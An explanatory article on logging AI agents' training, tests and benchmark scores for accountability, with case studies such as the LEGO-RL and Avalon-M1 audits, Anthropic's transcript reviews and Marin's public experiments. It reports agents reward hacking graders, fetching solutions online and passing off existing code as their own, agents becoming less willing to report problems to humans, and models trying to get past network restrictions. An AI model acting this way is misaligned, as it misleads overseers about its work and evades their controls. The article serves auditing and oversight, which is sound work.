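# Logging an AI agent's training, tests and benchmark scores for accountability

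## What is recorded when an agent is trained and tested

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions in an environment to reach a goal. The environment may be a simulated robot arm, a web browser or a folder of code, and the agent may be a small neural network or a large language model with tools. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks many times, a program gives its actions a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Developers log these attempts, and the tests that follow, mainly to find out whether training is working. Outsiders may later want the same logs to check a published score or work out why an agent did damage.

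### One episode, from first observation to dashboard

CartPole, a standard teaching task, is small enough to follow in full. A cart with a pole hinged on top slides along a track. The agent pushes the cart left or right and receives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls. The task comes with Gymnasium, an open-source library that gives training environments a common interface.

An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, in training or in testing. Engineers also call it a rollout. It begins when the program resets the environment and receives the first observation, here the position and speed of the cart and the angle and turning speed of the pole. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, chooses a push. The environment carries out the push and returns the next observation, the reward, two flags and a small dictionary of extra information. The flag "terminated"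 means the task itself ended, here because the pole fell. The flag "truncated" means something outside the task, usually a step limit, cut the episode short. The loop repeats until one of the flags is true.

To record data from this loop, a developer wraps the environment in a layer of code, called a wrapper, that every step passes through. Gymnasium supplies one called RecordEpisodeStatistics. It totals the rewards and counts the steps, and when the episode ends it writes three values into the dictionary: r, the episode's return (the sum of its rewards); l, its length in steps; and t, the elapsed time. If the pole falls on step 23, r and l are both 23.

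Training software then displays these three numbers on a screen. AgileRL's *Metrics and Logging* describes a training library in which each agent accumulates its own figures, a second object gathers them from all the agents in training, and a report goes simultaneously to the console, a spreadsheet file and any tracking tools the developer has switched on. TensorBoard charts the numbers and histograms that a training program writes to its event files. MLflow and Weights & Biases store a run's metrics with its settings, output files and model versions, so that developers can compare runs. Developers see the results on a dashboard, which displays aggregate metrics over time and ideally links to the episodes behind them. An aggregate metric is a single figure computed from many episodes, such as the mean of the last hundred returns. The return from our 23-step episode is one of the hundred averaged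 into a single point on the curve.

By default, Gymnasium's wrapper for recording episode statistics keeps only the last 100 episodes in memory. Gymnasium's tutorial *Recording Agents* sets up a run of 10,000 episodes with that default and then plots its "learning curve" from the same memory, so the curve would cover only the final 100 episodes and number them from zero. (The tutorial also prints a line for every episode, so anyone who saved those lines could draw the full curve.) Its testing example has a different error. Four episodes return 23, 15, 200 and 67, and the sample output correctly gives the average as 76.25, but the code adds the returns without dividing and would print 305. It would also print a success rate of 100%, because it counts any return above zero as a success, and in CartPole the agent earns some reward even if the pole falls almost at once. These errors matter little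 in a tutorial, but they are a reason to keep each metric's formula alongside the metric on a dashboard that other people rely on.

### The usual training metrics

Most training dashboards show some version of these six:

- Return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, which most libraries average over recent episodes.
- Episode length is the number of steps the agent took before the episode ended.
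- Loss is the quantity that each training update tries to make smaller, and a falling loss does not by itself mean that the agent is getting better at the task.
- Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions.
- KL divergence measures how far one policy's action probabilities lie from another's.
- Throughput is the amount of experience the system gets through per second, in environment steps or, for a language model, in tokens (pieces of words).

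If a policy chooses action *a* with probability *p(a)*, its entropy is −Σ *p(a)* log *p(a)*. A policy that pushes left and right equally often has an entropy of 0.69, and one that pushes left 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.06. A sudden drop in entropy can mean that the agent has stopped exploring. The KL divergence of policy *q* from policy *p* is Σ *p(a)* log(*p(a)*/*q(a)*), so an update that shifts even odds to 60:40 gives a divergence of about 0.02.

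Libraries can use similar labels for different measures, which can mislead outsiders. In RLinf's *Training Metrics*, approximate KL compares the policy before an update with the policy after it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a library that trains language models, uses "kl" for the distance between the current model and a fixed reference model. The change at each update can stay small while the distance from the reference model grows large over a whole run.

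Training figures also need to be kept separate from test figures. A sample printout from Stable-Baselines3, another widely used library, shows 77,824 steps completed in 80 seconds, with a mean return of −227 in the training episodes and −157 in a separate evaluation. Both returns are correct. They can differ because an agent tries actions partly at random during training, and evaluation often switches that off. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) distinguishes a training curve, which describes how learning went, from a final test, which measures performance under fixed conditions. A held-out evaluation is a stricter test, with tasks and scoring that training did not use. Its result applies to one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one point in training, and is weak evidence of how a checkpoint from a week later would perform.

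### Four layers of record

The top layer is the run manifest, the file that ties a run to its code version, settings, data, model and random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices). Researchers can use it to identify a run and check whether someone could repeat it. Bista asks for the full settings, the identifier of the code version, the seed, the version of the environment and a run ID, and holds that a plot without them is not a reproducible result. When an agent is built on a rented language model, the model's name doesn't reliably identify it, because the company behind it can change the model and keep the name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents an auditing framework, TRACE, that therefore stores both the name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported back. A manifest takes up only a few kilobytes, so there is rarely a reason not to keep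 one.

Aggregate metrics show whether the agent is improving and whether the run is healthy. Bista calls for four kinds, covering the optimisation (loss, entropy, KL), the task (for a network controller, delays and lost packets), the data (which actions the agent takes, how old the stored experience is) and the machinery (speed, memory). The task metrics matter most to an outsider, because the reward is only the developer's stand-in for the task. Storage is again trivial, since twenty metrics, each logged a thousand times as an 8-byte number, take up 160 kilobytes.

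Per-episode rows show how well each episode went and how it ended. Stable-Baselines3's *Monitor Wrapper* can save the return, length and time of every episode to a file, plus any extra fields the developer names. ManiSkill, a set of simulated robot tasks, stores more in each row: the arguments that reset the task, the control mode, the number of steps and the information available at the end. A researcher can use that row alone to recreate the task exactly as the agent met it, but what the agent then did is stored in a separate step-by-step file. At a hundred bytes a row, 10,000 episodes take up about one megabyte.

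The bottom layer is the full transcript, a complete record of what the agent saw and did in one episode. It includes the instructions, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and grading. Producing a transcript for a language-model agent involves a good deal of software besides the model. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control loop that turns a model into an agent. The harness is the software that runs the agent on a benchmark, stores its transcripts and grades it. The grader is the program, model or person that scores the episode.

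An agent's final answer is a poor guide to the input it was working from. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, the harness shortens the model's input when it grows too long by replacing older tool results with a placeholder that gives the length of the removed text and its location on disk. A reader who has only the tool results could easily think that a file was still in the model's input fifty rounds after the harness removed it. TRACE addresses this by logging the whole input before every model call. It also logs each tool call and each change to the agent's memory and files, and hides the logging software from the agent. Transcripts often include the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer or action, but whether that text is a trustworthy account of the decision is disputed.

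Keeping this layer costs money, and how much depends on how the developer stores it. Suppose an episode runs for 109 rounds, the length of one *RECLAIM* episode, and each round adds 2,000 characters. Storing each round once takes about 0.2 megabytes. Storing the whole input again before every call takes about 12 megabytes, because the early rounds are saved repeatedly. At that rate, 10,000 episodes would fill 120 gigabytes. Developers who train at scale therefore have a motive to save only a sample. The code in the Gymnasium tutorial does this with video, recording statistics for every training episode but video for only one in 250.

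Stored records take up disk space, but they let a developer ask new questions later. *Scientist World* (2026), a test environment for research agents, keeps the agent's log, its final workspace and the jobs it submitted, so that an old trial can be rescored without running the agent again. The layers of records are most useful when they are linked. The system in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) writes a dashboard with an accuracy curve that links to the details of each iteration, including the prompts, the responses and the reason for keeping or reversing the change.

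### What a mean hides

Suppose two agents each attempt ten episodes. Agent A scores 50 every time, while Agent B scores 100 in five episodes and 0 in the other five. A dashboard that plots mean return shows both agents at 50.

| Figure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 50 | 50 |
| Median return | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 50 |
| Lowest return | 50 | 0 |
| Episodes scoring 50 or more | 100% | 50% |
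| Episodes scoring 80 or more | 0% | 50% |

The median does not distinguish the two agents, although people often recommend it as a more robust average. The standard deviation, the lowest return and the pass rate do, but A has the higher pass rate with a pass mark of 50, and B with a pass mark of 80. Someone who chooses the pass mark after seeing the scores can therefore choose which agent ranks higher, so the manifest should specify it beforehand.

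Finding out why the agents differ requires the row for each episode. A task identifier would show whether B's zeros all come from one type of task. The reason each episode ended is just as important. A *RECLAIM* episode can end because the model stops calling tools, reaches the cap on rounds, uses up its computing budget, overflows its input or hits an unrecoverable error. Five zeros caused by unrecoverable errors might mean that a good agent ran on a broken server. A's identical scores could mean that the agent is steady or that the harness ran the same seed ten times, and the seed column would show which.

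The rows don't show whether B earned its high scores by doing the task or by exploiting a flaw in the grader. Exploiting a flaw this way is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward or test score without accomplishing the intended task. Telling the two cases apart requires the transcripts or a second, independent measure of success.

### Whether the record itself is sound

All of this assumes log integrity, meaning that a record is complete, was accurate when written and has not been altered since. A log can be complete without being accurate. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), an agent works in a loop on a prediction program, and an append-only log records every attempt, including those that the agent discarded and those that crashed. This protects well against quiet deletion, but the labels in the log are the agent's own judgments of its work and can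 be wrong.

*StructRL* (2026) guards against changing the plan once the results are in. Before running each block of experiments, the researchers wrote down its tasks, seeds, measures and decision rule. They also stored a SHA-256 checksum of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The paper lists departures from the plan, including a run that crashed for lack of memory and was repeated with the same seed. Most papers offer less than this. However, a checksum held only by the researchers proves little about when they made it. Depositing it with someone else on the same day would fix this with little effort.

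### Transparency and accountability

Transparency lets someone see the record, while accountability also requires that someone can use it to question a named party and require an answer. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, uses a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. The process has three phases (information, explanation and consequences), and logs supply the first. Busuioc argues that accountability requires transparency but that transparency alone does not produce it. If a developer publishes all twenty scores of agents A and B, anyone can see B's zeros, but nobody has to explain them.

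*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) adds that the questioning has to come from outside, since someone accountable only to themselves is not accountable. It names four goals that accountability can serve: compliance, record-keeping, oversight and enforcement. Record-keeping here means recording conduct so that a forum can challenge it.

Developers, outside auditors and regulators all use these records. The developer reads the aggregate metrics daily and can open any transcript or rerun anything that looks odd, but this internal review does not make it accountable to anyone else. An outside auditor usually has to work with what the developer provides, so it needs the manifest, the rows, the transcripts and some assurance that no unfavorable records were removed. The auditor can compel the developer to answer questions only if a contract or law gives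 it that power. A regulator may have that power and be able to penalize poor answers, but it often relies on an auditor or its own technical staff to know what to ask.

Novelli and colleagues describe the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a system that no one can hold any of them responsible for a failure. Agent training fits this description, since one team writes the environment, another writes the grader, and a third starts the run. Bista's manifest identifies the run very well but doesn't name the person who approved it, which would take only a few more bytes to record.

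## Checking training episodes across many environments: LEGO-RL and Avalon-M1

Training a language-model agent soon produces more transcripts than anyone can read. If a coding agent trains in batches of 64 tasks and attempts each task eight times, each batch produces 512 episodes, and 126 batches produce about 64,500. Reading their transcripts at five minutes each would take one person more than two and a half years of full-time work.

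*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to fix software bugs. The training framework, also called LEGO-RL, runs the model inside existing coding harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenHands SDK, without rewriting them. At the end of each episode, a grader runs the project's tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. The framework's dashboard links the reward curves to the episodes behind them, which helps developers choose the few transcripts worth reading.

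### The LEGO-RL dashboard

When the reward drops, developers first check the panel that counts how many episodes ended for each reason. The panel also shows how long each stage took and how often the agent used each tool, which helps developers tell a broken server from a worsening agent. Du and colleagues show this panel for their Claude Code run at step 103, partway through training. Of 34,816 episodes, 94.1% had completed, and the other 2,050 or so had timed out or failed during task setup. An episode counts as completed if it produced a usable grade, whether or not the agent solved the task.

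The 5.9% figure is a snapshot; over the whole run, training left out 7.1% of episodes. The panel apparently didn't cover every batch up to step 103, because 34,816 is exactly 68 batches of 512. A live percentage is easy to misquote unless the dashboard also shows which batches it covers.

The transcript viewer puts the full record of an episode next to its reward and the reason it ended, so a developer who sees a high reward can check what the agent did to get it. The task grid has a row for each task and a column for each checkpoint. Colours show the share of attempts that succeeded, and a statistical test checks for trends. In the Claude Code run, the agent's success rate rose on 1,135 tasks and fell on 471 between the first and last passes through the tasks. The median fall was 0.125, or one attempt in eight. Many of these falls may be due to chance, so Du and colleagues don't treat them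 as proof that the agent forgot anything.

Four more panels cover narrower questions. One compares the probabilities the model gave its tokens when it acted with those the training software recomputes later. Another sorts failed attempts at validation, the regular test on held-out tasks, by how far the agent got. An optional panel uses a language model to suggest explanations, which a person then has to confirm. The last gives the share of tasks with mixed results. Training compares the eight attempts at a task with one another, so the agent learns nothing from a task it always or never solves, even if every episode completes. In the OpenHands run, the share of such tasks rose from 44.7% to 51.4%.

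Three failed runs show how the panels are used. In one, a fault in task setup meant that only 60 of 172 episodes reached the grader, and the validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150, which looked like a sudden loss of skill. In another, all 1,024 episodes ended after a single turn, and the transcripts showed a mismatch between the model's tool calls and the software that read them. In the third, the agent itself had deteriorated. Its average number of turns fell from 18.9 to about 1, and a late transcript contained shell commands written as ordinary text, with no tool call to run them. Du and colleagues caution that these diagnoses identify plausible causes but don't prove them.

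### Crashed episodes and wrong grades

LEGO-RL keeps a crashed episode in the batch but gives it a weight of zero, so it has no effect on the model. To see why, consider how training scores an attempt against the others at the same task. If attempt *i* earns reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + a tiny constant)

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose three of eight attempts succeed, three fail and two crash because a server is down. If the crashes counted as failures, the mean would be 0.375, each success would get an advantage of about +1.29, and each failure or crash would get about −0.77. Training would then discourage whatever the model was doing when the server went down. Without the crashes, the mean is 0.5, each success gets +1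 and each failure gets −1.

Episodes that reach the limit on turns or tokens keep their grades, because the agent itself used up the allowance. Timeouts are harder to classify. LEGO-RL treats them as noise from the environment, but an agent can also run out of time by working slowly. In the OpenHands run, the agent's own activity took up 91.3% of the average episode. If training leaves out every timeout, it never penalises this slowness, and an auditor who received only the episodes used for training wouldn't see it.

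A grader can also give a zero to a correct solution. When developers suspect this in the validation scores, they can regrade the affected episodes outside the training loop and correct the curve. These corrections can be large enough to change a comparison. Du and colleagues compared four sets of training tasks, and technical failures had given some of their validation episodes a zero. Recalculating the results over only the tasks that ran changed them by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The four starting scores came from the same checkpoint, and the correction narrowed their spread from 2.4 points to 0.8.

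This is a good reason to regrade, but developers should keep the original grades beside the new ones. LEGO-RL also lets them remove crashed episodes from an index before analysis. Someone who sees only the curve for the remaining episodes can't check whether the developer removed faulty data or unfavorable results.

Logging software can fail without warning. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and LEGO-RL logs these choices so that training can repeat them. An early version reserved too little space and wrote zeros instead of reporting an error, so the log held only 24% of the choices. After Du and colleagues found the fault, coverage rose above 99.8%. They also did not keep the transcripts from step 0 of the Claude Code run, so for one analysis they had to use step 0 from an earlier run with identical settings.

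### The Avalon-M1 audits

Du and colleagues used one kind of task and one way of grading it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments, including software projects, trading simulations and games. The model works as a team of up to nine agents that share a reward. With so many graders, a developer can't assume that any of them is sound. Zarov and colleagues audited the environments throughout training.

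They held an audit round every one to three days, and each covered between 10,000 and 100,000 episodes, which they call sessions. From each session they extracted every tool result, every error and the reason the session ended. They then ran four kinds of check:

- Run-wide rules look for events that should never happen, such as a session with two final results or a reward that isn't a finite number.
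- Health rates give the share of sessions that each environment loses to technical failures.
- Signatures are searches for known signs of trouble in the agents' tool calls and outputs, such as attempts to read the grader's files.
- Score patterns cover groups of sessions with exactly the same score and the three best sessions in each environment. For those three, the researchers rebuilt the agents' finished work from the record of edits and checked what it did.

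Zarov and colleagues confirmed every finding in the raw event logs before acting on it. This step is worthwhile because a search for suspicious commands also picks up harmless ones. Only a small part of a round gets close attention. Three sessions from each of 147 environments make 441 sessions, or between 0.4% and 4.4% of the round.

Over the run they merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories (the code folders that define the environments). The most common problems included these, and some repositories had several:

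| Problem | Repositories fixed | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the agent revealed part of the answer | 60 | Return only correctness, scores and counts |
| Technical failures ended sessions | 49 | Set explicit limits and recover from crashes |
| The grader scored repeat submissions again | 48 | Lock the result for each session |
| Wrong grades or broken tasks | 34 | Correct or drop the task |
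| A trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 | Correct the score for chance |
| The agent passed off existing software as its own work | 15 | Check the source and how it was built |
| The agent could recover the solution from its surroundings | 14 | Remove the solution and restrict the network |

Many of these problems are ordinary software faults, and they affect training as much as reward hacking does. Zarov and colleagues point out that training treats a false zero as a real result, and that false zeros tend to follow particular behaviours. False zeros therefore teach the agent something wrong, whereas purely random errors would only slow its learning.

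When one loophole was closed, agents often exploited another. After the researchers removed later versions of the code from one software environment, agents fetched the project or its fix from the internet in 24 of 66 audited sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Some of the new checks also blocked honest work. An environment therefore needs another audit after every repair.

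The audits can miss changes in an agent's behavior, because all four checks look for faults in the reward or the environment. In separate safety tests, Zarov and colleagues found that in two of three scenarios, their agents became less likely to report problems to humans as training progressed. A change like that could leave every score and health rate looking normal. The researchers also audited their own run. To their credit, they published a long and unflattering list of faults, but outsiders still have no measure of how many the audits missed.

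### From a rising curve to a decision

In one Avalon-M1 environment, agents must build an interpreter for WebAssembly, which is a program that runs code in that format. Suppose the mean reward rises from 10 to 14.4 over a few days, which would look like progress on a dashboard. This rise is invented, but the cluster of scores below comes from the audit.

A developer first checks whether the mean still covers the same kinds of sessions. If more of the weak sessions crash and drop out, the mean rises even if the agent hasn't improved. A change in the task mix or the grader's version can have the same effect, so the run manifest is worth checking too.

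If nothing there has changed, the next step is to look at the individual scores behind the mean. Zarov and colleagues found that 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly 28.74. Independent attempts at a complicated program should not agree to two decimal places so often. If the other 172 sessions still averaged 10, this group would account for the entire rise to 14.4.

The developer then opens one of the 53 transcripts and rebuilds the submitted program from the edits recorded there. The program gives the same answer to every test case, and that answer is right often enough to earn 75% of the best honest score. The developer checks the raw logs to make sure the extraction hasn't distorted the record, and looks for the same trick in the other 52 sessions.

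Zarov and colleagues change the scoring for tasks where a program must accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones. They use Youden's J, which is the share of valid cases accepted plus the share of invalid cases rejected, minus 1. A program that rejects everything gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. They also test new scoring rules on deliberately useless programs, which should all score about zero.

The reward curve will probably fall after the grader changes, even though the agent is no worse than before. The developer should mark the date of the change on the dashboard and record who approved the new rule. Changing the grader also doesn't undo what the model learned from the old rewards, so someone has to decide whether to continue from the current checkpoint or go back to an earlier one, and the reason should be recorded.

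### Anthropic's reviews of its own training episodes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports some of this work in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's tests and risks. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 already had a section reviewing the model's behaviour in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a training data review that covers reward hacking and lying in training environments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on monitoring during training and evaluations. Anthropic again drew on monitoring during training and reviews of internal transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

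*Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts with recursive-summarisation tools. These tools summarise transcripts, then summarise the summaries, until the text is short enough for a person to read. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The system card also has a section on large-scale monitoring of the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it works, on training transcripts.

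The review covered several hundred thousand transcripts, far more than people could read. But an outsider would need the total number of training episodes to know what share was reviewed. Anthropic also did the reviewing itself, and a summary can leave out the one odd command that revealed a behaviour. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies. If that access included training logs, evaluators could draw their own sample of transcripts and compare it with the company's account.

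### Storing every episode and reading a sample

A small sample can easily miss a rare behaviour, such as the successful attempts to get around the network restrictions, which occurred in about 1 episode in 10,000. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of episodes and someone reads *n* episodes at random, the chance of missing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 episodes this is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. To get the chance below 5%, someone would have to read about 30,000 episodes and recognise the behaviour every time it appeared. A reader who notices it half the time would need about 60,000.

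Spreading the sample over many environments also leaves few transcripts from each. A thousand transcripts from 147 environments is about seven per environment. If agents cheat in 10% of the sessions in one environment, seven transcripts from it will contain no cheating almost half the time.

Storing every transcript costs much less than reading them. By the end of the OpenHands run, the average episode had grown to about 91,000 tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, the text of 64,500 episodes of that length, stored once, would take up about 23 gigabytes. Token probabilities and other data would add to this, but the text alone fits on a cheap memory stick, so a developer saves little by storing only a sample.

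It is better to store everything, run automatic checks on all of it, and divide the reading between suspicious episodes and a random sample. Reading suspicious episodes is the quickest way to find faults in a grader, but it can't show how common a behaviour is, because the developer picked those episodes for being unusual. The random sample is for estimating that, within limits. If a developer reads 1,000 random transcripts and finds no cheating, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or about 190 episodes in a run of 64,500.

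## Training records open to the public: from OPT-175B to Marin and INTELLECT

Du and colleagues, Zarov and colleagues and Anthropic all audited their own training, and everyone else has to rely on what they chose to report. A few projects publish their training records, some while training is still under way. Most of these projects began with language models rather than agents, so their records cover the run as a whole in more detail than they cover individual episodes.

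### The OPT-175B logbook

According to @Scale's conference programme, Meta made OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, available to researchers in May 2022. It also published the logbook its engineers kept during training. OPT-175B learned by predicting the next token in a large body of text and is not an agent, so there were no episodes, tool calls or rewards to log.

Hardware caused much of the trouble. *OPT* (2022) reports that failures among the 992 GPUs (the chips that did the training) led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and that engineers took more than 100 machines out of service. For each manual restart, they paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. The paper also estimates more than 70 automatic restarts by comparing the number of machines removed with the number of manual restarts, so Meta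 apparently had no exact count.

The engineers also changed the settings during the run. When the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Early on, they lowered the limit on the size of the gradients (the signals that drive each update) from 1.0 to 0.3 because this made training more stable.

A finished loss curve shows almost none of this. Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes the bad stretch and leaves no visible break in the curve. Loss curves also usually count training steps rather than days, so a week of broken machines doesn't appear. *opt 175b*, an outsider's notes on the run, puts the job's uptime at between 51.7% and 58.9%, which means it was down more than 40% of the time.

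Outsiders can use the OPT record to find out how much hardware failures disrupted a large training run. According to Wolfe's *Understanding the Open Pre-Trained Transformers (OPT) Library*, the notes also reveal total development costs. But outsiders can't tell from the record whether the training data contained answers to the tests on which Meta reported scores, because Meta described the data but didn't release it.

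Few developers have followed Meta's example. Three years later, the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that complete logbooks are published only "on rare occasions", and the one it cites is OPT's. *LLM360 K2* (2025) includes a table of the hardware failures in its training run, which happened almost every week. The team also saved 360 checkpoints.

### Marin's public experiments

Marin tries to make public both what happened in training and what its engineers expected to happen, which outsiders can't check from a logbook alone. David Hall and Percy Liang started the project at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes Marin as an "open lab" that shares its code, data, experiments, settings and training logs.

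Under Marin's guidelines, contributors begin an experiment by opening a public GitHub issue that describes the change, the model sizes, the metrics and the result they expect. They then submit the code with a small trial run and an estimate of the full cost. If reviewers approve it, the full experiment runs with a link to live metrics on Weights & Biases, and the contributor adds the results to the original issue. Other companies host both the issue and the metrics, which makes it harder for Marin to invent a prediction afterwards. But the guidelines also ask contributors to update the issue's description at the end, so readers may need to check the edit history for the original wording.

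Marin also has an index, *Selected Experiment Reports*, which lists the conclusions of many experiments next to their issues and metrics. The index is curated by hand and includes only experiments with at least one run or report, so counting the issues is a better way to find out how often Marin's predictions fail.

Marin forecasts the results of its largest runs before training begins. It predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*), and the run finished within 1% of that, or about 0.02 (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Comparing the forecast with the result is a good test of whether the team understands its training method, though a low loss doesn't show whether the model is useful or safe.

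The forecast for Marin's newest and largest model, with 535 billion parameters, is harder to interpret. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the team used runs 300 times smaller to predict the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts text. It calls the prediction a lower bound because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. If the model beats the forecast, the forecast may have been too cautious or the improvements may have helped.

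Outsiders could follow Marin's training run on a live dashboard. The run finished on 5 November 2026, and *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) marks the main changes on the loss curve, including a new data mix and two increases in the length of text the model could handle. It also links faults to public issues. In one, a calculation went wrong about once in 10,000 steps, in about one run in ten. Dial found such problems partly by looking through many plots by hand, which outsiders with the same plots could also do.

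### A failed run and a leaked test

Marin's record is most valuable where training went badly. In an earlier run of a 32-billion-parameter model, the loss kept jumping and then recovering. Outsiders watching the charts disagreed about how much this mattered, and some told the team that the run was doomed. One of them, Luca Soldaini, suggested skipping unusually large updates, and the team tried it. The team also tightened the gradient limit and added another filter, which they accidentally turned off for several thousand steps. According to Marin's retrospective, none of this fixed the problem. Two attempts to rescue the run from step 80,000 also failed, and the team discarded them. The jumps stopped after the team changed the model's architecture.

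The team then trained the model for 32,000 more steps on a mix with more specialised, high-quality text. The resulting model scored a surprisingly low 54.7 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The team traced this to a file of GSM8K test questions in one of the training datasets. They had changed their code to leave the file out, but the cluster was still using a copy of the dataset made before the change.

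The leaked answers lowered the model's score, although leaks usually raise scores. The standard test puts special tags around calculations, but the leaked questions lacked them. After training on those questions, the model performed poorly when the tags appeared. An outsider who looked only for suspiciously high scores would have missed the leak.

The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the stage with cleaner maths data and a better way of shuffling it. The GSM8K score rose to 69.1. The abandoned attempt had used 1.07 trillion tokens, about a seventh of all the training on this model, and none of that appears in the final model's loss curve.

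An outsider can use this record to find out whether and how test questions got into the training data. It doesn't show how much of the 14-point rise came from removing them, because the team changed the shuffling and the rest of the maths data at the same time. Someone could test this by repeating the stage with only the leaked file removed. That would take about 2 × 10²³ operations (using the usual estimate of six per parameter per token), or roughly 140,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its top speed. Few outsiders can afford this, so most will have to trust the team's explanation even though the code and data are public.

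Posting a hypothesis in a GitHub issue beforehand, as Marin does, protects well against hindsight in a small experiment but much less in a run that lasts months, where the engineers keep changing course. According to Marin's retrospective on its 8-billion-parameter model, the team hadn't planned the training phases in advance and made decisions as deadlines and data changed.

Marin now also does reinforcement learning, which brings it closer to agents. Its newest finished release is Snowball v0.1, from 29 October 2026. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) links to a public map of more than 100 versions of the model, each with its data, code, experiments and design decisions. Only 14 of them led to the release. When a model is the best of 100 on a set of benchmarks, luck probably makes it look a little better than it is, and an outsider who knows how many candidates there were can allow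 for that.

Feuer's main claim is only that Snowball is about as good as GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Snowball's average rank across the benchmarks is 8.13 and GPT-OSS's is 8.93, where lower is better. The gap would have to be 4.14 to be statistically significant, so the data don't show that Snowball is better.

### INTELLECT and episodes from untrusted machines

Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, went further with INTELLECT-2 in 2025 by letting outsiders produce the training episodes. Anyone could contribute a machine and watch the run's progress on a public dashboard. These machines ran the model on maths and coding problems, and Prime Intellect used the results to update it.

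A contributor might cheat, for example by running a smaller model to save money. Prime Intellect's technical report on INTELLECT-2 describes a defence built around a method called TOPLOC:

1. The contributor's machine downloads the current model and works on tasks that a fixed formula assigns, so it can't choose the easy ones.
2. While the model writes, the machine makes a compact fingerprint of the largest values inside the network, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. It submits this with the episode.
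3. A validator runs the finished text through the same model and compares the values with the fingerprint. This is much faster than writing the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once. The comparison allows for small differences, since different chips round numbers differently.
4. Other checks look for answers that stop too early, tokens that the model was unlikely to choose, and rewards outside the permitted range. Prime Intellect rejects episodes that fail and can exclude the contributor.

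The fingerprints are cheap to store. An episode of 32,000 tokens needs about 258 kilobytes, roughly twice the size of its text.

A match is good evidence that the contributor ran the right model on that text, but it does not show that the reward was deserved. An honest contributor could pass the check with an episode in which the model exploited a flaw in the grader. The checks also protect Prime Intellect from its contributors, but they do not protect the public from the company. To repeat them, an outsider would need the episodes, the fingerprints and the exact checkpoint that produced each episode.

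Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on a single large cluster rather than on contributors' machines. The company released the model on 26 November 2025, and it was still the newest INTELLECT model on the company's list of announcements in mid-2026. The announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, says the company has released the weights, training software, datasets, reinforcement-learning environments and evaluations.

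The environments are especially useful to an auditor because anyone can submit a useless answer to one of the graders and see whether it earns a reward, as Zarov and colleagues did with their own scoring rules. But an outsider would need the training transcripts to find out how often INTELLECT-3 exploited such a flaw during training. Prime Intellect has published the four million model-written reasoning traces of SYNTHETIC-2, but it made them to train other models, and they don't record how INTELLECT-3 learned.

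### What the projects publish

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, develops the OLMo language models. Ai2 reports in its OLMo 2 paper that it released the training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders can search the data for benchmark questions, or test the checkpoints to find out when the model learned a skill. It is harder to find out how many earlier runs Ai2 abandoned.

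People often call all of these projects "open", which isn't very informative. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* recommends treating openness as a matter of degree and looking at each part of a system separately. In the table, "not listed" means that the item isn't on the project's own list of what it releases.

| Part of the record | OPT-175B | Marin | INTELLECT-3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
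| Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Settings | Yes, with changes | Yes, with changes | Yes | Yes |
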